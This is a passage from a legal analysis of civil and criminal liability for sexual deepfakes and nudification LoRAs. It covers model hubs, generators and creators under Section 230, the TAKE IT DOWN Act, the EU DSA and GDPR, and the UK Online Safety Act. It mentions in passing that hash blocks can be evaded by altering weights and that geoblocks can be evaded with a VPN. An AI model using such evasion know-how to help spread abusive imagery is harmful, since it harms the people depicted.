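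Public authorities have also used older laws. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law. Those defendants ran services with an obvious purpose, so a similar case against B would be harder, particularly if B gave the LoRA away and ran no business.

### Can V sue under federal law?

If V is a child, section 2252A already lets her sue anyone who harms her by breaking that section or section 1466A. She can seek compensation, punitive damages and a court order against further distribution. Her claim against D would be straightforward if she could identify him. She could also sue B over sexually explicit sample images, but a claim based only on the LoRA would face the same obstacles as a prosecution.

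The DEFIANCE Act would give adults a new federal claim over sexual deepfakes. Under the bill, a victim could choose a fixed award of $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, instead of proving her losses, according to Terms.law's *DEFIANCE Act*. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* lists it as "held at the desk", awaiting action in the House, and the Riverfront Times still described it as a proposal in July. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its status is worth checking on Congress's website.

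The bill would help V more against D than against B. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026) describes claims against people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit sexual forgeries, or who receive or possess them with intent to distribute. D produces a forgery by generating a picture of V, but if D keeps the picture private, V's claim would depend on whether the final text requires an intent to share it. B produces only a LoRA, so V would again need a sample image or other evidence connecting B to the forgery.

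## Does US law protect the hub?

US law largely protects C, the hub in the earlier example, when it stores B's LoRA and lets people download it, but probably not when it runs the LoRA and produces a picture of V. The difference matters because C is often the only party V can find. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing that defends the state's ban on nudification tools, cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

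The protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to shield websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

### How Section 230 works

A company that relies on Section 230 has to show three things. An Arizona court set them out in *Kostov v. Go Daddy* (2025), one of the cases in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026):

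- The company provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website.
- The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of certain information.
- Someone else provided that information.

If all three are true, the claim fails, whether the plaintiff wants compensation or an order to take something down. In *Kostov*, the court rejected claims for defamation, negligence and harassment on this basis against a company that registered domain names and hosted websites. It let a request for information about who had registered the site continue because the company had not addressed that request. V may be able to get B's account details from C even if she can't sue C for hosting the file.

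C meets the first element easily. A claim usually meets the second if C could avoid it only by checking, changing or removing what users upload. A complaint from V doesn't change this. In *Espinha v. Elite Universe* (2025), a California court held that Section 230 protects a website that refuses to remove a post on demand.

The third element causes the most disputes because content can have more than one provider. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Nearly every website shapes its users' content a little, so courts ask whether the company made a *material contribution* to what makes the content unlawful. Merely displaying a post is not enough. In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit gave the example of a company that did contribute materially, by paying researchers to uncover confidential phone records and then selling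 them.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so the Justice Department could prosecute C for knowingly distributing child sexual abuse material, or under the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But courts have generally not extended this exception to victims who sue for damages over the same crimes. In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), two survivors sued because people had used Apple's products to store and share abuse images of them. Goldman reports that the court saw problems with the claims under Section 230 and with the evidence of Apple's state of mind. State criminal law has no separate exception. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, states can enforce only laws that are consistent with Section 230. Section 230 also has an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims, but these would rarely apply to a model file.

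Another exception, for intellectual property, may help V in some places. Many states give people a right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to *federal* intellectual property, so Section 230 blocks claims based on that state right there. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) and let a television presenter's claim over her photograph proceed. If V could show a commercial use of her likeness, she might have a claim against C in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco.

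### Storing the file

C's case for protection is strongest for storage. The closest precedents concern apps and other programs. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), the Third Circuit applied Section 230 to a malicious program that one user had posted in a chatroom and another had downloaded. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that failing to remove a malicious app from an app store was a publishing decision. A LoRA is data, so it fits the word "information" at least as well as a program does. The Second Circuit noted both decisions in *EZ Lynk* but did not decide whether software counts as information, so the question remains open in its region, which includes New York.

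*EZ Lynk* also shows how a hub could lose its protection. EZ Lynk sold a device for reprogramming a car's engine computer and ran an online service where drivers could download software, called tunes, written by other people. Some were "delete tunes", which switch off emissions controls. The US government sued under the Clean Air Act, and the trial court dismissed the claim because third parties had made the tunes. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of delete tunes before launching its system and ran a Facebook group with one of them, where drivers got help installing the tunes. The judges thought these allegations could mean that the company had recruited the makers and encouraged the unlawful part of their work. They decided only that the case could continue, so later evidence may still support immunity.

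Goldman objects that the reasoning could threaten every app store, since they all give developers technical specifications and review their apps. His objection is persuasive for C's routine dealings with uploaders. C should not lose protection merely because it publishes a list of accepted file formats or because B used the same upload form as everyone else. But the government alleged more specific conduct, and C would be in a comparable position if its staff invited a well-known maker of nudity adapters to test the site before launch, or helped users on its forum to get a LoRA of V working.

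By contrast, a federal court in California rejected a Section 230 defence at an early stage of *Fleites v. MindGeek* (2025), a case about child sexual abuse material on Pornhub. It did so because the plaintiff alleged that the company had reviewed, categorised, tagged and optimised the videos, with tools that encouraged criminality. Hubs also categorise files. Labelling a file as a LoRA contributes nothing unlawful, but a category that C created for "undressing" models might.

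If C trains the LoRA for a paying customer, it can hardly argue that someone else provided the whole file. But C can screen uploads without weakening its defence. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another California federal court found that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate content.

### Ranking and recommending

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 would protect C if it promoted B's file. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that Section 230 protected Facebook even though its algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users, and the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result the same year. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit refused TikTok immunity after its algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that if recommendations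 can lose immunity, other AI features may too. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without answering it.

A March 2026 ruling favours platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said Meta had amplified fraudulent advertisements for a Chinese penny stock. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the claim because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's targeting tools were neutral, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

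C is probably safest when D types V's name into a search box and the site returns B's file. Recommending the file in a personalised feed is riskier, at least in the Third Circuit, and endorsing it could be riskier still. In *Niedziela v. Viator* (2025), a woman injured on a tour sued the booking site, and the court treated the site's "Badge of Excellence" as its own contribution to the listing. A "staff pick" badge on B's LoRA would also be C's own statement, although V would have to connect the badge to what made the file unlawful.

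### Running the generator

On the same day as *Suddeth*, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss a similar case, *Bouck v. Meta*, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had helped write the advertisements. If a scammer told Meta's tool to promise astronomical returns, it would generate more text, images and videos promoting that message. The judge accepted that the tool would have produced none of this without the scammers' "inspiration" but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

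C's generator contributes even more than Meta's tool did, because D types a few words and C's computers produce the entire picture. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, writes that the ruling "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms". But the ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court and rested on unproven allegations. Judge Seeborg also dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 on other grounds. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta made false statements, but that argument turned their case into one about securities fraud, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

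C can still argue that the picture is third-party content. A made the base model, B supplied V's face and D asked for the nudity. C's software handles every prompt the same way, much as a word processor handles every letter. That kind of neutrality was enough in *Suddeth*.

The argument against C is stronger. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it creates, even "in part", and C made the unlawful picture. D's prompt alone would not have shown anyone V's body. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that immunity is more likely to apply when AI extracts other people's words, as a search engine does, than when it generates something new. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say years later.

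C could also argue that the model itself is the other "information content provider". According to Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh has objected that immunity for defamatory AI output would leave victims with no one to sue. V, by contrast, has a claim against D in principle, but it is little use if she can't identify him. Jess Miers, another law professor, argues that AI systems are not independent speakers because developers tightly control them.

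Hugging Face Spaces are a harder case, because users write the apps that run on the company's computers. The company can argue that the app is third-party software and that any picture comes from the app's author. V would answer that the company's machines still produced the picture. Her argument is weaker here than against a generator that C designed and sells under its own name.

Lawsuits over Grok may produce the first important ruling on image generators. A federal judge in California has refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has also sued a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that other plaintiffs argue xAI is instead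 responsible for what Grok makes.

### Can a state regulate the hub directly?

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools could apply to C as well as B. But MPR News reported on 2 October (*U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026) that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban after xAI challenged it as unconstitutional. Anyone relying on the law should check whether the block is still in place and whom it protects.

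According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the ban covers images "altered or generated" to show an intimate part that the original picture did not. That wording fits C's generator well and weakens B's argument that a LoRA only creates new pictures. xAI objected that the law requires no proof of a guilty mind and so penalises companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The state replied that xAI knew about the misuse and had failed to stop it.

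Even if the law survives the constitutional challenge, Section 230 could prevent Minnesota from applying it to a file that C merely stores. Two 2025 rulings on Airbnb show where that protection may end. A Louisiana court upheld New Orleans' requirement that Airbnb verify a rental before taking a booking fee, because the city was regulating a transaction. A Nevada court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 objection to rules that required it to monitor and deactivate listings. By the same reasoning, a state would have a better chance of stopping C from selling generated pictures than of making it inspect every upload.

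### The duty to remove intimate images

V has a quicker remedy if C displays an intimate picture of her, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such pictures, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026).

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. It also covers services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It sets no minimum size for a service. Civitai very probably qualifies because it has a large public gallery of users' images. Hugging Face mainly hosts models, data sets and apps. The Act doesn't list these as user-generated content, but the word "including" introduces its list, so other kinds of content may also count.

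V's request must identify the picture and where to find it, state her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, and include her signature and contact details. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a tracking number. Platforms that break the rules face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If C ignored valid requests about 20 pictures and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.06 million. V can complain to the FTC, but the Act does not let her sue C for failing to remove a picture.

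The duty probably does not cover the LoRA. It applies to an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person. The Act takes that term from an older statute, which uses the US Code's definition of a visual depiction, and that definition includes stored data that can be converted into an image. V could argue that the LoRA is such data, as a prosecutor might in a case about child sexual abuse material, but her argument would probably fail for the same reason as the prosecutor's. The depiction must show an intimate part of V's body, and a LoRA trained on holiday photographs shows nothing by itself.

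A valid request therefore requires C to delete a nude sample picture from B's page, but not the LoRA that made it. If D uses the LoRA to generate a slightly different picture and posts it, V has to send another request, because the new picture is not an identical copy. The duty covers only published images, so it does not apply if D keeps the picture in a private account. C may delete the LoRA voluntarily, and Section 230 would protect C against most complaints from B.

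Section 230 should not help C resist the removal duty. C could point out that its immunity also applies to federal civil law, but a court would be reluctant to read an older statute in a way that made the newer one pointless.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material

If V is a child, C may also have to file a report. Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. A first knowing and wilful failure to report can lead to a fine of up to $600,000, or up to $850,000 for services with 100 million or more monthly users. A 2024 amendment set these amounts, which are worth checking against the current text.

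A sexually explicit sample picture of V would trigger the duty. A LoRA of a child with an innocent description would not, because nothing about it indicates one of the listed crimes. It would trigger the duty if B writes on the page that B trained it on abuse images, because C would then know facts suggesting that B possesses them. The list of crimes omits section 1466A, which covers obscene drawings, so C may not have to report a cartoon depicting child abuse.

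A company that hosts a generator has many more chances to learn of such crimes, because it receives the prompts and produces the pictures. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, xAI stated that it had made more than 70,000 reports to the center in 2026. The figure shows that a generator's operator can detect abuse on a large scale, but does not measure how much abuse the operator misses.

### What V must prove if immunity fails

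Even if Section 230 doesn't protect C, V still needs a valid claim against it. If C's generator made the picture, V can try to hold C responsible for C's own conduct, for instance by arguing that a generator without filters is a defective product. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* used this approach against a chatbot company after a teenager's suicide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that this approach lets plaintiffs avoid arguments about whose speech the output is.

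If V instead claims that C helped D, the main obstacle is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires knowing and substantial assistance, and the companies had done little more than let the group use services open to everyone. Their algorithms treated its posts like any others. The Court said the result might differ for a company that provided its services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods.

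C is therefore unlikely to be liable just because it knows that some customers abuse its generator. V has a stronger case if she sends C a link to B's LoRA and C keeps running it, because C then knows about a particular wrong and is actively helping with it. C might reply that only its software saw her complaint. Meta made a similar argument in *Bouck*, saying that automated tools had reviewed the advertisements, and Judge Seeborg called it "confounding". Goldman criticises him for dealing superficially with the difficult question of what a machine "knows".

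Copyright cases offer a different test. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for distributing file-sharing software with the aim of promoting infringement. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music, and had not tried to filter out infringing files. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Court narrowed liability for other people's infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the two ways to prove this intent: the provider induced the infringement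 or "sold a service tailored to infringement".

A general hub would probably pass that test even if it knew about many harmful files. C would risk liability if it advertised that its generator could undress anyone, or built a separate service for that purpose.

*Cox* doesn't bind a state court that is deciding whether C helped someone invade V's privacy. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion argued that other forms of secondary liability remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). In a brief supporting Sony, Boyden (2025) argued that civil aiding and abetting requires knowledge, not intent, and that copyright law should follow the same rule. The Court did not adopt that rule for copyright, but the rule may still describe ordinary civil law correctly. If so, V could have an easier time suing C for helping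 to violate her privacy than a record company would have suing over a song. C's lawyers will still cite *Cox* as a sign that the Court dislikes holding general services responsible for what their customers do.

The Minnesota Attorney General draws a broader lesson from *Grokster*, that when a tool has too many abusers to pursue individually, the practical option is to pursue its distributor. That is a good reason for a legislature to create a new liability, but a plaintiff suing under *Grokster* still has to prove intent.

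V may also have a copyright claim. If she took the photographs that B used, she probably owns the copyright in them, and Section 230 gives C no defence to a federal copyright claim. After *Cox*, she would struggle to win damages from C. But copyright law has its own takedown procedure, which protects hosts that promptly remove material after a valid notice. Courts have not settled whether a LoRA contains copies of its training photographs, so C could refuse to remove it, though it might decide that deleting one file is cheaper than litigating the question.

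### Should Congress narrow the immunity?

The argument for leaving Section 230 unchanged is that C cannot tell from the weights whether a likeness model is for film posters or abuse, and it may receive thousands of uploads a day. If every complaint exposed C to a lawsuit, it would have good reason to delete lawful models too. Much of the immunity's value also comes from early dismissal, since the expense of a long case could bankrupt a small hub even if it won. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported EZ Lynk in CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

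Opponents think courts have stretched a rule about speech to cover dangerous products. *Sanity Prevails* (McBrien, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, calls EZ Lynk's defence one of the technology industry's most egregious attempts to do this. V's strongest objection is that the immunity doesn't depend on what C knows. C can read her complaint, understand exactly what B's file is for, and keep distributing it without owing her anything. A rule that removed protection only after a specific, credible complaint would address this without requiring C to inspect every upload, although people could misuse it to get lawful models removed.

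Courts are already moving in this direction for generative AI. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges have become more reluctant to grant immunity at the start of a case. Congress has moved more slowly. An undated draft from the Office of Senator Warner would remove a company's immunity for speech that it was paid to make available or helped to create or fund. That would clearly expose C's paid generator to liability but leave free storage mostly protected. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Any such bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

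## What must hubs do under EU and UK law?

In both the EU and the UK, C can generally store B's LoRA until it learns that the file is unlawful, and must then remove it. US law is more lenient, since C can usually keep distributing the file after V complains. But the European rules help V only if some other law makes the file itself unlawful. In the UK, the new tool offences may do so. In the EU, her best argument is probably under data protection law.

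### How the Digital Services Act protects hosts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 6 protects a host from liability for a user's upload if the host has no actual knowledge that the upload is illegal, or removes it "expeditiously" after finding out. To keep this protection against a claim for damages, the host also has to act once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

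A host that loses this protection is not automatically liable. V or a prosecutor still has to show that C broke a national law, and that law may require more than knowledge.

C doesn't lose protection merely by running a search function or knowing that some users upload illegal files. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform's knowledge removes protection only when it concerns specific illegal content. That case concerned an older directive, but Article 6 keeps the same basic rule. Protection is harder to claim for C's hosted generator, because Article 6 covers only information that a user provided. C would have to argue that D "provided" a picture by typing a prompt.

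Article 8 forbids member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to actively look for illegal activity. C may still screen uploads, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose protection just for doing so in good faith.

Platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as "very large". They must assess the risks their services create, including gender-based violence, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. At the end of 2025, the Commission had designated neither Hugging Face nor Civitai, but it updates its list, so this may have changed.

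### What happens when V sends a notice?

Under Article 16, every host must let people report illegal content electronically. V's notice should include:

- her reasons for thinking the content is illegal
- its exact location, normally a web address
- her name and email address, which are unnecessary if she is reporting child sexual abuse
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate.

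A notice gives C actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". V should therefore link to the LoRA's own page, say that B trained it on her photographs without permission, and point to any title, tag or sample picture that shows a sexual purpose. She would achieve little by linking to B's profile and writing that he makes deepfakes.

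The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Model weights are information, so a LoRA can qualify. But the DSA doesn't itself make any content illegal, so V has to rely on another law.

| What V reports | Law that may make it illegal | Would a notice make this clear? |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude sample picture of her | National law on intimate images; data protection law | Usually |
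| A web app for undressing people | The AI Act ban | Usually, if a business openly offers it for that purpose |
| A LoRA called "V undressed" | Data protection law; a national tool offence, if one exists | Probably |
| A LoRA of V with a neutral title | Data protection law | Often not |

The AI Act ban is of little use against the two LoRAs because a LoRA alone probably isn't an AI system. The EU's current minimum rules on sexual deepfakes of adults concern images, so national criminal law on the tools varies. If one member state makes it a crime to supply nudification tools, "V undressed" may be illegal content there but not in a neighbouring country, and C might block the page only for visitors from the first state.

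The neutral LoRA is difficult because C can't easily tell whether V agreed to it, or whether it depicts her or someone with the same name. B might also claim it is for satire or art. C could reasonably ask V for more evidence before removing the file.

C must confirm that it received the notice, decide on it diligently and objectively, and tell V the outcome and how she can challenge it. If C removes the file, it must give B its reasons. C must also alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which could include child sexual abuse.

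The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days for removal. It also does little about what D does at home. As Seck and Maier point out, it can address sexual deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms.

### Is a LoRA of V personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. B processes V's personal data by collecting her photographs and training a model on them. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which might include training at home, but under the *Lindqvist* ruling B can't rely on that exemption after making the model public.

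It is less obvious that the finished file contains personal data, because nobody can find V's face by reading the numbers in it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from the weights or obtain it through prompts. The board also discusses models designed to provide information about people in the training data, such as a generative model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice.

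A LoRA that imitates V's face is the visual equivalent, so a data protection authority would very probably treat it as personal data. However, the board's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

B would then need a legal basis for publishing the file. V has not consented, and B could hardly argue that an interest in sexual pictures of her outweighs her privacy. A neutral LoRA of a politician, published for satire, would be easier to defend because the GDPR requires member states to allow for freedom of expression.

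If B has no legal basis, V can demand erasure, complain to an authority or sue for compensation. According to the board, authorities can order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model. V can make this argument even where the AI Act and criminal law don't cover the file. However, a company normally has up to a month to answer an erasure request.

V's right to erasure applies against a "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. B is clearly a controller. A recent judgment makes it harder for C to argue that it only stores files for B and so is not one.

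### The *Russmedia* judgment

An unidentified person used the Romanian marketplace Russmedia to post a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it quickly when she complained, but other websites had already copied it. Russmedia argued that its role was purely technical, although it reserved the right to use the content, eucrim reports.

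On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in an advertisement, even though a user had placed it. In *CJEU Case C-492/23*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights describes the issue as one of joint control with the advertiser.

According to August Debouzy's *Toward a two-tier liability regime for online platforms*, the operator must check advertisements for sensitive data, which includes information about someone's sex life, before publication and verify that publishing it complies with the GDPR. If the advertiser is not the person described and can't show that person's consent, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless another exemption applies. The operator must also take effective measures against unlawful copying by other websites, according to Mondaq.

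The Court also held that Russmedia could not use hosting protection to avoid these duties. The case involved the older directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes that the same protection is now in Article 6 of the DSA. August Debouzy expects the Court's reasoning to apply there too, and the DSA's text supports this because it leaves the GDPR unaffected.

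Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment extends. A LexBlog commentary urges caution because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and a particular kind of marketplace. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether smaller companies and platforms with many advertisements can realistically do what the Court requires.

C resembles Russmedia if it lets anonymous users publish material about other people and uses it for its own commercial purposes. The duty to check before publication would most plausibly apply to a nude sample picture of V or a page titled "V undressed". C could not avoid this duty by saying that the picture is fake, because the advertisement in *Russmedia* was also false. A LoRA with ordinary portraits is different, because the GDPR doesn't treat every photograph of a face as sensitive. C might still be a controller of that file and have to answer V's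 erasure request, but it would probably not have to check B's page before it went online.

The Court did not regard Russmedia's duties as general monitoring. But in practice, C could hardly find the uploads that contain sensitive data without examining all of them. Until the Court applies the judgment to another kind of platform, a hub can't be sure how much checking it has to do.

### When does the UK's Online Safety Act apply?

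The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services on which users can encounter content that other users upload. "Content" includes data of any description, so a site that shared only model files could qualify. The service can be any size, but it must have a link to the UK, such as a significant number of users there.

C has to assess the risk of illegal content on its service and take such content down swiftly once it is aware of it. For "priority" offences, which include sharing intimate images without consent, the Act also requires C to have proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering the material.

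B's LoRA may itself be illegal content. Content can be illegal under the Act if publishing it is a crime against an individual, and supplying the LoRA may be a crime under section 66I. V therefore has a more direct argument than under the DSA. That argument would be weaker for a general nudity adapter, whose maker had no particular victim in mind.

However, the sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that created the tool offences don't add those offences to the list of priority offences, though other sections in the same part of the Act add several new pornography offences. Unless another provision adds the tool offences to the list, C has to remove B's LoRA when it learns what the file is, but doesn't have to design its systems to stop such files from appearing.

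If V is a child, C may also have a duty to report. New regulations require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report child sexual abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. The duty would apply much more clearly to an abusive sample picture than to a LoRA with no pictures.

The Act fits a hosted generator less well than a public gallery, because if D makes a picture of V and keeps it in a private account, no other user encounters it. Wiggin describes a similar concern that some AI chatbots fall outside the Act. The government now has a power to deal with this and, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, could use it to extend many of the existing duties to providers of "AI services". Anyone advising a hub should check whether the government has done so.

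### The 48-hour rule

Since 29 June 2026, UK law has also required services to have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most. Search engines have a matching duty to stop people from finding the image through their results.

V, or someone acting for her, has to identify the image, declare in good faith that it is an intimate image of her, and provide contact details. The deadline doesn't apply if C considers that the content is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the person reporting it has no authority to report it. C could abuse this exception to reject inconvenient reports, but it has to offer V a fast complaints procedure.

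The UK rule covers copies that are "the same, or substantially the same", whereas the American rule covers only identical ones. If D crops a picture of V and posts it again, C should remove the new version without waiting for another report. A new picture from the same LoRA, with a different pose and background, probably isn't substantially the same.

Like the American rule, the UK's 48-hour rule probably doesn't cover the LoRA, because it applies only to content that amounts to the offence of *sharing* an intimate image. V can use the rule against B's nude samples, but for the LoRA she has to rely on C's general duty to remove illegal content swiftly. C might therefore remove the images within two days while it is still deciding what to do about the LoRA.

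MLex's *UK to require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours* (2026) reports that when the government proposed the rule, it warned that platforms could be fined up to 10% of global revenue or blocked in the UK. A service also commits a crime if it fails, without reasonable excuse, to take steps Ofcom has formally ordered on intimate images.

### What Ofcom expects hubs to do

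Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend how services can meet their duties. A service that follows them counts as complying, but it may use other methods if they work.

In May 2026, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* recommended "hash matching" for certain services. This technique turns a picture into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures already identified as abusive. Similar pictures produce similar hashes, so the software can often recognise a resized copy.

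Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) apply the measure to services that carry photographs, videos or other visual images. The measure could cover C's public gallery and the samples on B's page, but not the LoRA. Hash matching also can't recognise a picture that D has just generated, because no database contains it yet. C could block exact copies of a banned LoRA with an ordinary file hash, but an uploader could get around this by changing a few weights or merging the LoRA into a base model.

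On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced further measures, this time on child sexual abuse material, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The UK government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) says pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find this material. Services should also ban users who share it and stop them from returning. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the changes and said services would also have to act against abuse material not yet in any database.

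The requirement to ban users may matter most to a hub. If B posts an abusive sample picture, C would have to remove B's account as well as the picture, preventing further uploads from that account. But B could avoid a ban by posting a LoRA without samples.

These measures are not yet binding. The UK government's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) describes them as draft amendments that Ofcom submitted on 16 November. Parliament normally has 40 days to object before Ofcom can issue a code.

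### Can a hub commit a tool offence by hosting a file?

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects several kinds of internet company from the tool offences. The rules for intimate images of adults (section 66K) and for child sexual abuse images (section 46B) are almost identical.

A "mere conduit", such as a broadband company, isn't liable for a user's data if it only carries the data and doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the data. A cache, which keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, is also protected, but it must promptly delete its copy once it learns that the original is gone or that a court has ordered its removal.

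C is a host, and storing B's LoRA is not a crime if three conditions are met:

- B was not acting under C's authority or control.
- C did not know, when B uploaded the file, that it was an unlawful generator.
- C promptly removed or blocked the file once it did know.

If a moderator recognised an abusive LoRA and approved it anyway, C would fail the second condition even if it deleted the file the next day.

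These rules help C most with child sexual abuse generators. The ordinary defence to possessing or supplying one requires C to prove that it had no cause to suspect what the file was, whereas the hosting protection requires only that C did not know. A hub that ignored suspicious tags might therefore fail the ordinary defence but still have hosting protection. That seems generous to a company that avoids looking closely, though Ofcom could still penalise it for poor systems.

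V's complaint may not give C the necessary knowledge about a neutral LoRA. If she writes only that the file imitates her, C learns that it depicts a real person but not that B made it for intimate images. She should include evidence of that purpose, such as a forum post where B advertises the file for making nude images of her.

The protection for hosts covers storing a model but not running it. If C loads B's LoRA into its hosted generator and sells the pictures, C is offering a service, and the tool offences expressly cover services. A prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the offence, including the required purpose. C has no hosting protection for a LoRA that it trained for a customer, because the customer supplied only the photographs.

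The Act has a separate offence for people who run or maintain websites with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. This could apply to the administrator of a dark web forum for abusive LoRAs, but it wouldn't apply to C just for moderating its site badly.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have mostly pursued services that make or display images, not hubs that store models. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran the nudification site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Neither fine was for undressing people without their consent, which the tool offences now address more directly.

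In January 2026, both Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X over sexual images that people had made with Grok. Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026) argues that pursuing the platform was more practical than pursuing its many users. The Commission could rely on the DSA's strongest duties because it had already designated X as a very large platform. It can't enforce those duties against a hub it hasn't designated. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* now examines how services deal with intimate images more generally.

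Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025, citing the burden and legal risk of complying with the Online Safety Act. The block may since have been lifted. While in force, it reduces British users' access to harmful fine-tunes, although they can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location.

The withdrawal may leave a British victim worse off in one respect. If C blocks the UK, people in other countries can still download a LoRA of V and make pictures of her, but Ofcom will have little basis for regulating C. The Act regulates services with links to the UK, and a victim's living there does not by itself create one.

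### Does the EU act too late?

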